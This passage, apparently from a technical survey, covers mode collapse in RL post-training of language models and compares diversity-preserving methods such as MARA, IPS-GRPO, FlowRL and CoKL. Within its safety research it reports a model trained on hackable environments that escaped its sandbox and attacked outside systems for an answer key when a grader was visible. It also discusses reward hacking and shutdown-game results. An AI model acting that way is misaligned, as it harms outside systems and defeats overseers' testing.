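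The locked models kept abilities that their ordinary answers did not reveal, which supports the premise that an unused strategy can return. However, the experimenters suppressed the models' performance on purpose, so the result is relevant to mode collapse but does not show that collapsed strategies return as easily. Demonstrations avoid the sampling problem, but only for strategies that someone already knows.

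More recent results by Owain Evans and colleagues, recounted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, show that narrow training can change a model's answers on subjects outside its training data. A model that learned to write insecure code began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Another model, which learned the nineteenth-century names of birds, began to express nineteenth-century views on other matters, such as the place of women.

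OpenAI researchers tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, they used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up a small share of the training data. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved scores for reward hacking and for detecting deception, and training without health or science data improved the health scores.

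The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Hostile prompts that badly destabilised the comparison model affected it much less, and later training on harmful examples eroded its good traits less. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens basic patterns of behaviour that apply in many domains.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that training can improve behaviour it never sampled. It weakens the safety argument, at least for broad traits that appear in many kinds of task. But a benchmark average can hide a rare exception, because a test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly miss an exploit that the model uses once in 100,000 answers.

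### Many strategies, too few situations

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a model can behave well on a wide range of tests and still misbehave badly in one kind of situation. Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. As Astral Codex Ten explains, they wanted to know how such flawed tasks affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

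In simulated security tests, Hacker Opus broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The version from which its training started never made such attacks. Yet Hacker Opus did no worse than an ordinary Claude model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it. Qi and colleagues could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

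Sampling more answers to the same ordinary prompts would have been a poor way to find this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of rollouts when it can see a grader, but in only one in ten million otherwise. A developer who samples 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts has a 0.1% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Ten rollouts with a visible grader would have a 97% chance of revealing it.

Tests can cover a wide range of situations without covering a wide range of strategies, and vice versa. A developer might test the median task with and without visible tests, with long and short lists, and with and without a grader, but see only method A each time because the policy has collapsed. This developer needs a broader policy. Another developer might have a policy that uses every known method on ordinary prompts, but never give it a prompt that announces a grader. In that case, the developer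 needs more varied prompts.

The experiment by Qi and colleagues shows a limit on what preventing mode collapse could achieve for safety training. Training had already sampled and rewarded cheating many times, so collapse had not hidden the harmful behaviour. Ordinary evaluations missed it because they didn't include the situations that brought it out. The experiment doesn't test whether preventing mode collapse makes safety training work better, because Qi and colleagues did not compare broad and narrow policies.

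It is unclear why the behaviour stayed within graded tasks, especially since the insecure-code experiment produced much broader changes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may understand cheating as part of passing its training, and so may not come to treat itself as generally malicious. The blog also describes a theory from the writer Nostalgebraist that reflexes, such as a habitual writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use. On this theory, harmful plans that take many steps do not carry over, because they would serve no purpose there. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguished tasks with automatic graders from tasks whose graders apply looser criteria. A model can hack an automatic grader outright, but can only flatter or game the looser kind.

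If either theory is right, the boundary could also keep corrections from carrying over, so training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests might do little to change its conduct on automatically graded tasks. None of these commentators tested that prediction, and OpenAI's results suggest otherwise, since training on realistic conversations improved scores for reward hacking.

Safe behaviour can also depend on a misunderstanding. In a game about shutdown, Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden safety measure because it did not resist interruption. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up. A developer would learn more by testing the model with a clearer explanation of the tile than by repeating the same game.

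The problem has also arisen with released models. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour. One is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the solver looks for a hidden token. Anthropic deliberately misconfigured the task so that no solution exists within the permitted systems, and the model must either give up or break the rules. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

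### Measuring which traits become common

The experiments described so far compare behaviour before and after training. Other research examines why a trait becomes more or less common during training. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, published by Redwood Research, explains this qualitatively: training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected.

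Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for turning such accounts into measurements. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is, so that a developer could find the pressure that makes a misaligned trait spread and address it at the source. The researchers report that they checked the framework empirically across several models and reinforcement learning setups.

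The framework is relevant to the safety argument because it addresses which pressures spread a bad trait, but it doesn't directly test whether a broader policy gives training a better chance to remove that trait. A developer could test this with the framework's measurements, for instance by comparing the pressures on one exploit under two training algorithms.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also studies how traits change, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let t be an output's score for a trait, and w its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait score is then

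$$\Delta \bar t = \mathrm{Cov}(w,t) + \mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta t\,]$$

where both terms average over the policy before the step. The first term is selection, the change that occurs because training makes outputs with the trait more or less likely. The second is transmission, the change that occurs because the same kind of output comes to have more or less of the trait.

The median task shows how mode collapse can spread a trait that the grader ignores. Suppose long comments appear in 80% of method A programs, 20% of method B programs, 10% of visible-tests programs and 30% of failing ones. The starting policy then writes long comments 42.5% of the time. If training raises the pass rate to 90% without changing the mix of passing strategies, the figure rises to 52.5%, because long comments are more common in passing programs than in failing ones. If the policy instead collapses onto method A with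 the same pass rate, the figure rises to about 74%. The extra 21 points come entirely from the loss of other strategies.

Selection accounts for all of that change. If the model also began to comment 90% of its method A programs instead of 80%, transmission would add another 8.8 points under the collapsed policy. The same arithmetic applies to harmful traits, so a security weakness that happens to be more common in the winning method will spread with that method even if the grader never rewards the weakness.

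To test the equation on internal traits, the researchers trained a model with GRPO for 20 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a small KL penalty. They tracked three features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components. Initially, one feature correlated with higher reward, one with lower reward, and one with neither. The researchers held the features' scores fixed, which removed transmission.

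A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, but the size and course of the change differed between features. Accuracy kept improving after these early changes levelled off. The sample was small, with three features over 20 steps, and the experiment did not compare methods that keep more or fewer strategies.

Estimates of selection from rollouts have the same limit as training. If no sampled output has a trait, the trait's score is zero throughout the sample, so its estimated covariance with reward is also zero, whether the grader would reward the trait, penalise it or ignore it.

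## Training objectives that keep every good strategy

One way to keep every good strategy in the policy's samples is to change the training objective so that the optimal policy uses them all.

Take a task with two correct strategies. The reference model uses the common one 9% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time, and it fails otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and failures earn 0. For now, each strategy is a single output. With an ordinary KL penalty and a β of 0.1, the target distribution gives the common strategy 90%, the rare one 10% and failures 0.04%. The common strategy is still nine times as likely as the rare one. (ACTDE, the update rule from *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, would leave the same ratio, because it ends up adding equal amounts to the logits of equally rewarded actions.)

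### MARA: a bonus for rare solutions

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition for two outputs to be equally likely in the target: the rarer output's lead in reward must equal β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards until every good output meets that condition:

1. Set a threshold τ, and count an output as good if its reward is at least τ.
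2. Among the good outputs in the batch, choose the one that is most probable under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good output y with the anchor's reward plus a bonus, and leave the other rewards alone:

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

4. Train as usual, with the KL penalty still in place.

In the example, the common strategy is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. A bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, about 0.22, raises the rare strategy's reward to about 1.22. The target distribution weights each output by its reference probability times $e^{\bar R/\beta}$. The bonus therefore multiplies the rare strategy's weight by nine, which exactly offsets its reference probability being nine times lower, and each strategy gets just under 50% of the probability.

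The bonus shrinks with β, so the target is almost the same at any small β. But as with an ordinary KL penalty, training can easily miss the target when β is small, because missing it barely lowers the objective. A policy that always succeeds but splits 90 to 10 has an objective only 0.37β below the maximum.

MARA works on whole outputs, so it needs no measure of diversity and no way to tell strategies apart. This is also a weakness. For example, the common strategy might consist of nine differently worded programs with a probability of 1% each, and the rare strategy of one program with a probability of 1%. All ten programs are equally likely under the reference model, so none gets a bonus, and the split between the strategies stays at 90 to 10. Real strategies can be worded in a vast number of ways, and MARA's optimum gives the most probability to whichever has the most accepted wordings.

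This problem doesn't arise in the task of replying with 1 or 2 at random, because each strategy has essentially one output. Nearly all the runs with an ordinary KL penalty had collapsed, but many runs with MARA learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. MARA worked with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty.

On open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it on separate prompts with another. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm that uses the other rollouts' average reward as the baseline:

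| Model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers per prompt | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA has better quality scores. The evidence that it increases variety is weaker, because the standard errors on the counts of distinct answers are about 0.25 and variety in meaning fell as much as it did under GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, but this table does not fully support that claim.

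MARA was also added to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. The reward combined how strongly a molecule was predicted to bind to its target with how easily chemists could make it. With MARA, REINVENT found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules, though some of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Broader measures of structural variety hardly changed.

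### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues remove the extra reinforcement that common strategies receive in ordinary policy-gradient training by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The algorithm treats the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The average scaled reward is then the plain sum of the rewards of all outcomes, and the rule for logits becomes

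$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - \sum_k r_k\Big) = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

If training starts from the reference model, the first changes in the example are:

| Behaviour | Probability | Change in logit, ordinary reward | Scaled reward | Change in logit, scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common strategy | 9% | +0.081 | 11.1 | +0.82 |
| Rare strategy | 1% | +0.009 | 100 | +0.98 |
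| Failure | 90% | −0.090 | 0 | −1.80 |

The common strategy gains nine times as much as the rare one with the ordinary reward, but slightly less than the rare one with scaling. The logits stop changing when each outcome's probability equals its reward divided by the sum of all rewards, so the two correct strategies end at 50% each. If the rare one earned only 0.5, it would end at one third and the common one at two thirds.

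The rule is the same as exact gradient ascent on $\sum_i r_i \ln p_i$. This sum falls towards minus infinity as the probability of any rewarded outcome approaches zero, so the optimum gives every rewarded outcome a positive probability.

The exact probability of each outcome is unknown in a real run, so Sinha and colleagues' algorithm, IPS-GRPO, samples a group of rollouts and estimates each probability as the share of the group that reached that outcome. It divides each rollout's reward by its outcome's share, or by a small minimum ε if the share is lower, and then makes a normal GRPO update.

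Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains three that use the common strategy, one that uses the rare strategy and four failures. The estimated shares of the correct strategies are 0.375 and 0.125, so their scaled rewards are 2.67 and 8. Standardising the rewards within the group gives each common rollout an advantage of +0.26, the rare one +2.32 and each failure −0.77. The rare strategy therefore receives three times as much total reinforcement as the common one. Plain GRPO would give every correct rollout +1, which would reverse that ratio.

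However, IPS-GRPO can reinforce the rare strategy only in groups where it appears. At the starting probabilities, the common strategy appears in 53% of groups of eight and the rare one in only 8%. Each strategy receives the same total scaled reward whenever it appears, so the common strategy still receives nearly seven times as much over many groups. The balance shifts towards the rare strategy once the common one appears in almost every group. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear in only about one in 12,500 groups, too rarely for IPS-GRPO to preserve it in a run of ordinary length.

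Reward scaling also depends on how the developer defines an outcome. If an outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct methods count as one outcome and scaling does not affect the choice between them. If every distinct text is its own outcome, each correct rollout in a group of eight has a share of one eighth, so all the rewards are multiplied by eight. Standardising then cancels that factor, which leaves plain GRPO. For the median task, a developer would need a program or a second model to recognise methods A and B.

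Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO mainly on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers, so it is easy to count the fraction that a model finds. Averaged over five seeds, replacing GRPO with IPS-GRPO raised this fraction from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional block structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. These are the largest gains in coverage on language models among the methods covered here.

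The gain depends on group size and ε. On the causal graphs, groups of four recovered only 18% of the answers, hardly more than GRPO. Groups of 16 recovered between 33% and 44%, depending on ε, and larger groups did no better. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which large groups estimate frequencies more accurately but also produce very large rewards for outcomes that appear only once.

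In the grid experiment where 35 paths led to one destination and 7 to another, IPS-GRPO kept reaching both destinations. It still settled on a few of the paths to each, because scaling preserves variety only between results that are defined as different outcomes.

The drug-design results look even stronger, but the baseline, REINVENT, performed far worse than in another study. On one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found about one. GX-Chen and colleagues used reward functions from the same earlier work and the same score threshold, but they report that REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 high-scoring molecules. The two teams must have set up the task or the baseline differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

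Sinha and colleagues also note that the method does not carry over directly to PPO with a learned value network or to tasks with intermediate rewards.

### GFlowNets and FlowRL

GFlowNets (Generative Flow Networks), which sample solutions in proportion to their reward, take their name from an analogy with flowing water. A total amount Z enters at the empty text and divides at each choice of token. Training adjusts the divisions until the amount that reaches each finished text equals that text's reward. A finished text has only one sequence of tokens leading to it, so the condition is that Z times π(y) equals the reward of y. The trajectory balance loss measures how far the model is from meeting it:

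$$\big(\ln Z + \ln \pi(y) - \ln r(y)\big)^2$$

Z is unknown, so a small network learns to predict it for each prompt. In the example, the loss is zero on both correct strategies when Z is 2 and each strategy has a probability of 50%, which is the same result that inverse probability scaling gives.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt this loss to long reasoning. They replace the reward with an exponential of the reward, and then multiply it by the answer's probability under the reference model. The second change matters most for rare strategies, because it turns the target into the familiar one for a KL penalty. (Their coefficient of 15 plays the part of 1/β, so it corresponds to a β of about 0.067.)

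With a β of 0.1 in the example, ln Z is about 7.7. For a correct answer, the loss is zero when ln Z plus the log ratio of the current to the reference probability equals the reward term, which is 10. The log ratio is then 2.3, so the answer has become ten times as likely as it was. The common strategy goes from 9% to 90% and the rare one from 1% to 10%. FlowRL's target therefore preserves the starting imbalance between the two strategies, even though the paper presents the method as matching the full distribution of rewards.

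Two practical changes move FlowRL's target further from the simple formula. First, it divides log probabilities by the length of the answer, because long answers otherwise produce huge gradients. As a result, if a correct 100-token answer becomes twice as likely, an equally rewarded 200-token answer has to become four times as likely for the loss to reach zero. Second, it standardises rewards within each group, so the target for a correct answer depends on how many other answers in the group were correct.

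Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++ on Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and a distilled DeepSeek model for code:

| Test | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32 billion parameters | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, 7 billion parameters | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% |

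FlowRL trailed GRPO at both model sizes on AMC 2023, one of the six mathematics benchmarks. Removing importance sampling, which corrects for rollouts generated by a slightly outdated copy of the model, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 35.6% to 26.7%, so the objective alone does not account for the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of solutions to AIME problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. They compared only trained models, so the result does not show how much of the original model's diversity FlowRL kept.

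Later comparisons are less favourable to FlowRL. In Sinha and colleagues' HypoSpace tests, it found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks and slightly more on the third. On a grid with several equally good corners, FlowRL and GRPO each settled on one corner.

### The dispute over reverse KL

*Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that FlowRL still tends to collapse because it uses reverse KL to measure the distance from the policy to its target. For a fixed target, switching to forward KL changes the best policy only if the model cannot match the target exactly.

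Real models may not be able to match the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a family of policies that does not contain it. The choice between two imperfect policies then depends on how far each is from the reference model and on 1/β times the difference in their pass rates, so a small β favours the policy with the higher pass rate.

Suppose the best broad policy that a model can represent uses two strategies in a 9 to 1 ratio and passes 95% of the time, while a policy that uses only the common strategy passes 99% of the time. The broad policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33 lower, but the collapsed policy's four-point advantage in pass rate gives it a higher score on the objective when β is below about 0.12. A forward KL divergence from the target would rule out the collapsed policy at any β, because it is infinite when a policy never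 uses a strategy that has positive probability under the target.

Computing the forward divergence would require samples from the target distribution, which nobody can draw directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an alternative, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), that works within each group of rollouts. DMPO gives rollout i a target share proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where α is a temperature. It then adds a penalty to the GRPO objective based on the squared differences between these target shares and the policy's own shares.

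In a group with one common solution, one rare solution and two failures, setting α to 1 gives each correct rollout a target share of 37% and each failure 13%. The two correct rollouts get equal targets regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. But if seven rollouts in a group of eight use the common solution and one uses the rare one, each gets a target share of one eighth, so the common strategy still gets seven eighths.

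Another difficulty is that DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log probability per token, to avoid favouring short answers. If the two correct programs are each 100 tokens long and one is nine times as probable as the other, its share is only 2% larger. Even if it were a million times as probable, its share would be only 15% larger. The penalty can therefore be close to its minimum while one strategy is far more common than the other.

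The experiments used problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. The main measure was the quality of a model's answer relative to a standard solver's, with invalid answers scoring zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text form, against 40.1% for GRPO. On visual versions it scored 43.1%, against 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On six mathematics benchmarks it averaged 44.5%, against 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL.

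These results show better solutions, possibly because of wider exploration, but the measure does not count strategies. The paper also reports lower entropy under DMPO than under GRPO, which it interprets as structured diversity. Without the GRPO term, distribution matching scored 38.5% on the visual problems, about the same as plain GRPO.

### KL penalties among correct answers only

An ordinary KL penalty makes a policy keep some of its failures as well as its good strategies. Developers can weaken the penalty, but *SAGE* warns that this often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1. Two methods from 2026 instead apply the penalty only to the mix of correct answers.

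*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL). The method starts by splitting the forward divergence into three parts. If q is the reference model's pass rate and p the policy's, and the signs + and − mark the distributions over correct and incorrect answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+\|\pi^+) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^-\|\pi^-)$$

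The first part discourages any change in the pass rate, and the last preserves the mix of failures. CoKL keeps only the divergence between the two distributions over correct answers. In the example, the optimal policy under CoKL passes every time and splits the correct answers 90 to 10 at any β. With a β of 0.5, an ordinary reverse-KL penalty would limit the target pass rate to 45%, and a forward-KL penalty would limit it to 59%.

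CoKL can therefore use a strong penalty without reducing accuracy. If the rare strategy fell from 10% to 0.1% of correct answers, the divergence would be 0.37. With the paper's β of 1, the penalty would be more than a third of the maximum reward, so it discourages collapse far more than an ordinary KL penalty with a β of 0.001.

To estimate the divergence, CoKL first samples the reference model's answers to a set of prompts and stores those that pass the checker. During training, it makes the stored answers more likely and the policy's own correct answers less likely, by amounts that cancel when the policy's mix of correct answers matches the reference model's. Unlike MARA and inverse probability scaling, CoKL can therefore reinforce a strategy that the current policy no longer samples, but only if the reference model used that strategy often enough for it to appear in the stored answers.

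In a small simulated problem with known correct actions, CoKL kept more of those actions in use than entropy, KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties did at similar accuracy. The language-model experiments instead measured whether Qwen3 models lost mathematical ability when they were later trained for chat. On a scale where 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a KL penalty, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with CoKL scored 72, 75 and 46 respectively. Their chat scores were slightly higher than those of models trained without a penalty.

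Imitating the stored correct answers retained almost as much mathematical ability, at 74, 73 and 43, but did slightly worse on chat. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rehearsing old answers. The experiment did not measure whether the models kept several ways of solving each problem.

Huang and colleagues arrive at a similar method, Conditional KL (CKL), by studying why the mix of correct answers drifts. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, an update that finds the best policy for a given KL penalty leaves the mix unchanged. But real updates contain sampling noise, which accumulates because each round of training uses the policy produced by the previous round.

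Suppose two correct strategies are equally likely, and noise moves the first one's probability to either 60% or 40% with equal chance. Its average probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Huang and colleagues show that expected entropy also declines when training rewards every output equally, provided that entropy is a concave function along the update. The result also holds when every output gets a reward of −1, even though common outputs then receive the most penalties.

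CKL penalises the drift directly. Huang and colleagues report that it preserves the variety of correct answers and limits reward gains less than an ordinary KL penalty does. Like CoKL, it is designed to keep the starting mix, so neither method would raise the rare strategy above 10% of correct answers.

### Noisy graders and reward hacks

All these methods rely on the grader to decide what is good. Add an exploit to the example that the reference model uses 0.1% of the time and that earns the full reward of 1. If each strategy is one output and all have the same length, the optimal policies divide the accepted answers as follows:

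| Method | Common | Rare | Exploit | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | 33% | 33% | 33% | A reward threshold |
| Inverse probability scaling | 33% | 33% | 33% | A rule that assigns each rollout to an outcome |
| FlowRL | 89% | 10% | 1% | A coefficient for the reward |
| CoKL | 89% | 10% | 1% | A checker or score threshold, and stored correct answers |

MARA and inverse probability scaling make the exploit as common as the honest strategies. A developer who reads 20 rollouts would therefore almost certainly see it, compared with an 18% chance under FlowRL or CoKL. If nobody checks, the exploit remains in a third of the model's answers. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour that the reward favours or penalises too little, and they recommend combining their method with constraints on harmfulness and factual accuracy.

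Random grading errors affect the methods differently. Suppose there are 40 kinds of failure, and the grader wrongly accepts each 5% of the time. Under inverse probability scaling, the optimal policy produces each kind in proportion to its average reward of 0.05. These rewards add up to 2, the same total as for the two correct strategies, so half of the policy's answers are wrong. A small reward for correct formatting would cause the same problem if many kinds of failure earned it. MARA's target depends exponentially on average reward, so with a β of 0.1 the same failures would make up about 0.04% of answers.

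MARA is more sensitive to errors around its threshold. It ignores differences in score above the threshold, so trivial ones don't decide which strategy survives. But a bad output that a reward model consistently scores just above the threshold is treated the same as the best one. When the range of scores is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch, so some outputs always count as good, even if the whole batch is poor. If CoKL's checker accepts a wrong answer before training, CoKL stores it, and the penalty then protects it throughout the run.

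None of the experiments in these papers tested safety training. The closest evidence comes from the GFlowNet that wrote adversarial prompts, which made the attacks more varied but not the behaviour of the model being corrected.

Inverse probability scaling would help developers correct rare harmful outcomes if they could compute exact probabilities. With the other rewards fixed, a harmful outcome with a reward of −1 would lose about 1 from its logit per unit of time however rare it became, whereas the ordinary correction weakens in proportion to the outcome's probability. IPS-GRPO doesn't maintain this steady correction because it can penalise only outcomes that appear in a group. If seven rollouts in a group of eight use one good strategy and the eighth is harmful, the harmful one gets an advantage of −2.65 with or without the scaling.

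## Keeping exploration going during a training run

A developer can also keep the usual reward and change which rollouts training uses, or how much each one counts. Each method below maintains variety in individual tokens, whole strategies or the sources of the rollouts.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that needed such a method. The run trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The first version had no entropy control, and token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became so alike that learning stalled, although the run showed no error. Each of the four later versions tried a remedy.

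### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds a small reward for spreading probability over more tokens. In Verma's second version the bonus was too large, and entropy rose until the model wrote incoherent text. A smaller bonus in the third version did not settle either. (Two summaries in the book disagree about how it failed. One describes a slower explosion and the other a return to collapse.)

The drift towards the most common strategy weakens as failures disappear, so a constant bonus that balances it early in training can overwhelm it later. Xu and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a coefficient of 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and the answers suddenly got much longer. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid games, by contrast, the same coefficient was too weak to dislodge poor strategies.

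Incoherent exploration makes rollouts differ without testing different strategies. If a 500-token program fails when any one token is wrong, raising the chance of error per token from 0.1% to 1% cuts the share of working programs from 61% to 0.7%. A failure is then almost no evidence about the method the program was using.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

Many algorithms make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and PPO's clipping rule limits the total change. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability is 20% higher than when the policy sampled it. A token that started at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while one that started at 90% never reaches it, because its limit would be 108%.

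DAPO, a training recipe published in 2025, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The rare token can then reach 1.28% in one batch. If it hit the limit in every batch, it would pass 50% after 16 batches instead of 22. The limit is not exact, since a single update can overshoot it. Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit tended to block updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit tended to block updates that would have reduced it. Relaxing only the upper limit therefore allows more updates that preserve variety.

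But clipping applies only to tokens that appear in a rollout. The change also does nothing when the algorithm makes only one update per batch, because the probabilities have not yet moved when it computes that update.

Verma's fourth version used the higher limit alone, and entropy still collapsed, but later. Verma warns that a test lasting a few hundred steps would have made the problem look solved.

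### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues use the relation between entropy and covariance to find the tokens that reduce entropy most. They subtract the batch averages from each token's log probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences to get the token's score. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small number of high-scoring tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises the policy for changing their probabilities.

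Verma describes Clip-Cov as holding back tokens that are already likely. But at low entropy, rare tokens in failed rollouts get the highest scores. If the average log probability is −0.25 and the average advantage is zero, a token with 99% probability in a rollout with an advantage of +1 scores 0.24, while a token with 2% probability in a rollout with an advantage of −1 scores 3.7. Clip-Cov then mostly stops training from making rare tokens rarer.

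The fifth version of the search agent combined Clip-Cov with the higher clipping limit and no entropy bonus. Clip-Cov skipped about 2 tokens in every 10,000, chosen from those that scored between 1 and 5. Entropy oscillated less and less, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750. This was the only version that neither collapsed nor exploded.

This result is weak evidence for Clip-Cov in particular, because this version also had a reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. The accuracy figures are even less reliable. The model scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, but two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. In a related run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

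In safety training, Clip-Cov may exempt from correction a rare token that opens a harmful answer, even when the grader has penalised that answer. It exempts few tokens per batch, so the effect may be small, but developers who rely on penalties for rare behaviour should check whether it weakens them.

### Balancing the entropy flow

Xu and colleagues propose adjusting every token's update instead of exempting a few. Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If U is the total estimated increase in a batch and D the total estimated decrease, it computes

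$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

and multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. With U at 1 and D at 3, λ is 0.5. The increase becomes 1.5 and so does the decrease, so the estimated net change is zero.

Xu and colleagues compared the token-level methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The accuracy column averages six mathematics benchmarks, and the other covers the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

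| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO had the highest accuracy and pass@32, and it kept entropy steady. It was 2.3 points more accurate than GRPO with one update per batch, which is the fair comparison because OPEFO also uses one. Its lead in pass@32 was equivalent to less than one AIME problem.

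The table is more useful as evidence that a developer watching only entropy would have ranked these runs wrongly. With one update per batch, GRPO's entropy still collapsed to near zero, but its pass@32 was higher than that of the run with a raised clipping limit on all four benchmarks where Xu and colleagues measured it. The entropy bonus raised entropy the most and had the lowest pass@32 on all four.

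It isn't clear how much of OPEFO's gain comes from balancing. The average λ over training was about 0.001, which is hardly any adjustment. Fixing λ at that value gave 49.8%, slightly below the 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch. The paper's ablation table shows an improvement only because its row for the one-update baseline repeats the scores of GRPO with eight updates. Any benefit from balancing must therefore come from varying λ between batches.

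Holding entropy constant is also a questionable target, because entropy should fall as a model gets more answers right. Keeping it level would require more varied answers, which could mean more strategies or just more ways of wording the same one. OPEFO also scales down penalties on rare tokens when those penalties would reduce entropy, so it has the same side effect as Clip-Cov.

### Rewarding rare correct solutions

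Methods that work on strategies need a way to recognise them. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger language model to read all eight rollouts for a problem and group them by overall approach. If $f$ rollouts share an approach, the method divides each one's GRPO advantage by $f^\alpha$, where α is between 0 and 1.

The group used earlier for inverse probability scaling had three common successes, one rare success and four failures. With α at 1, each common success gets +⅓ and the rare one gets +1, so the two strategies receive equal total reinforcement. Plain GRPO favours the common strategy three to one, while inverse probability scaling favours the rare one three to one.

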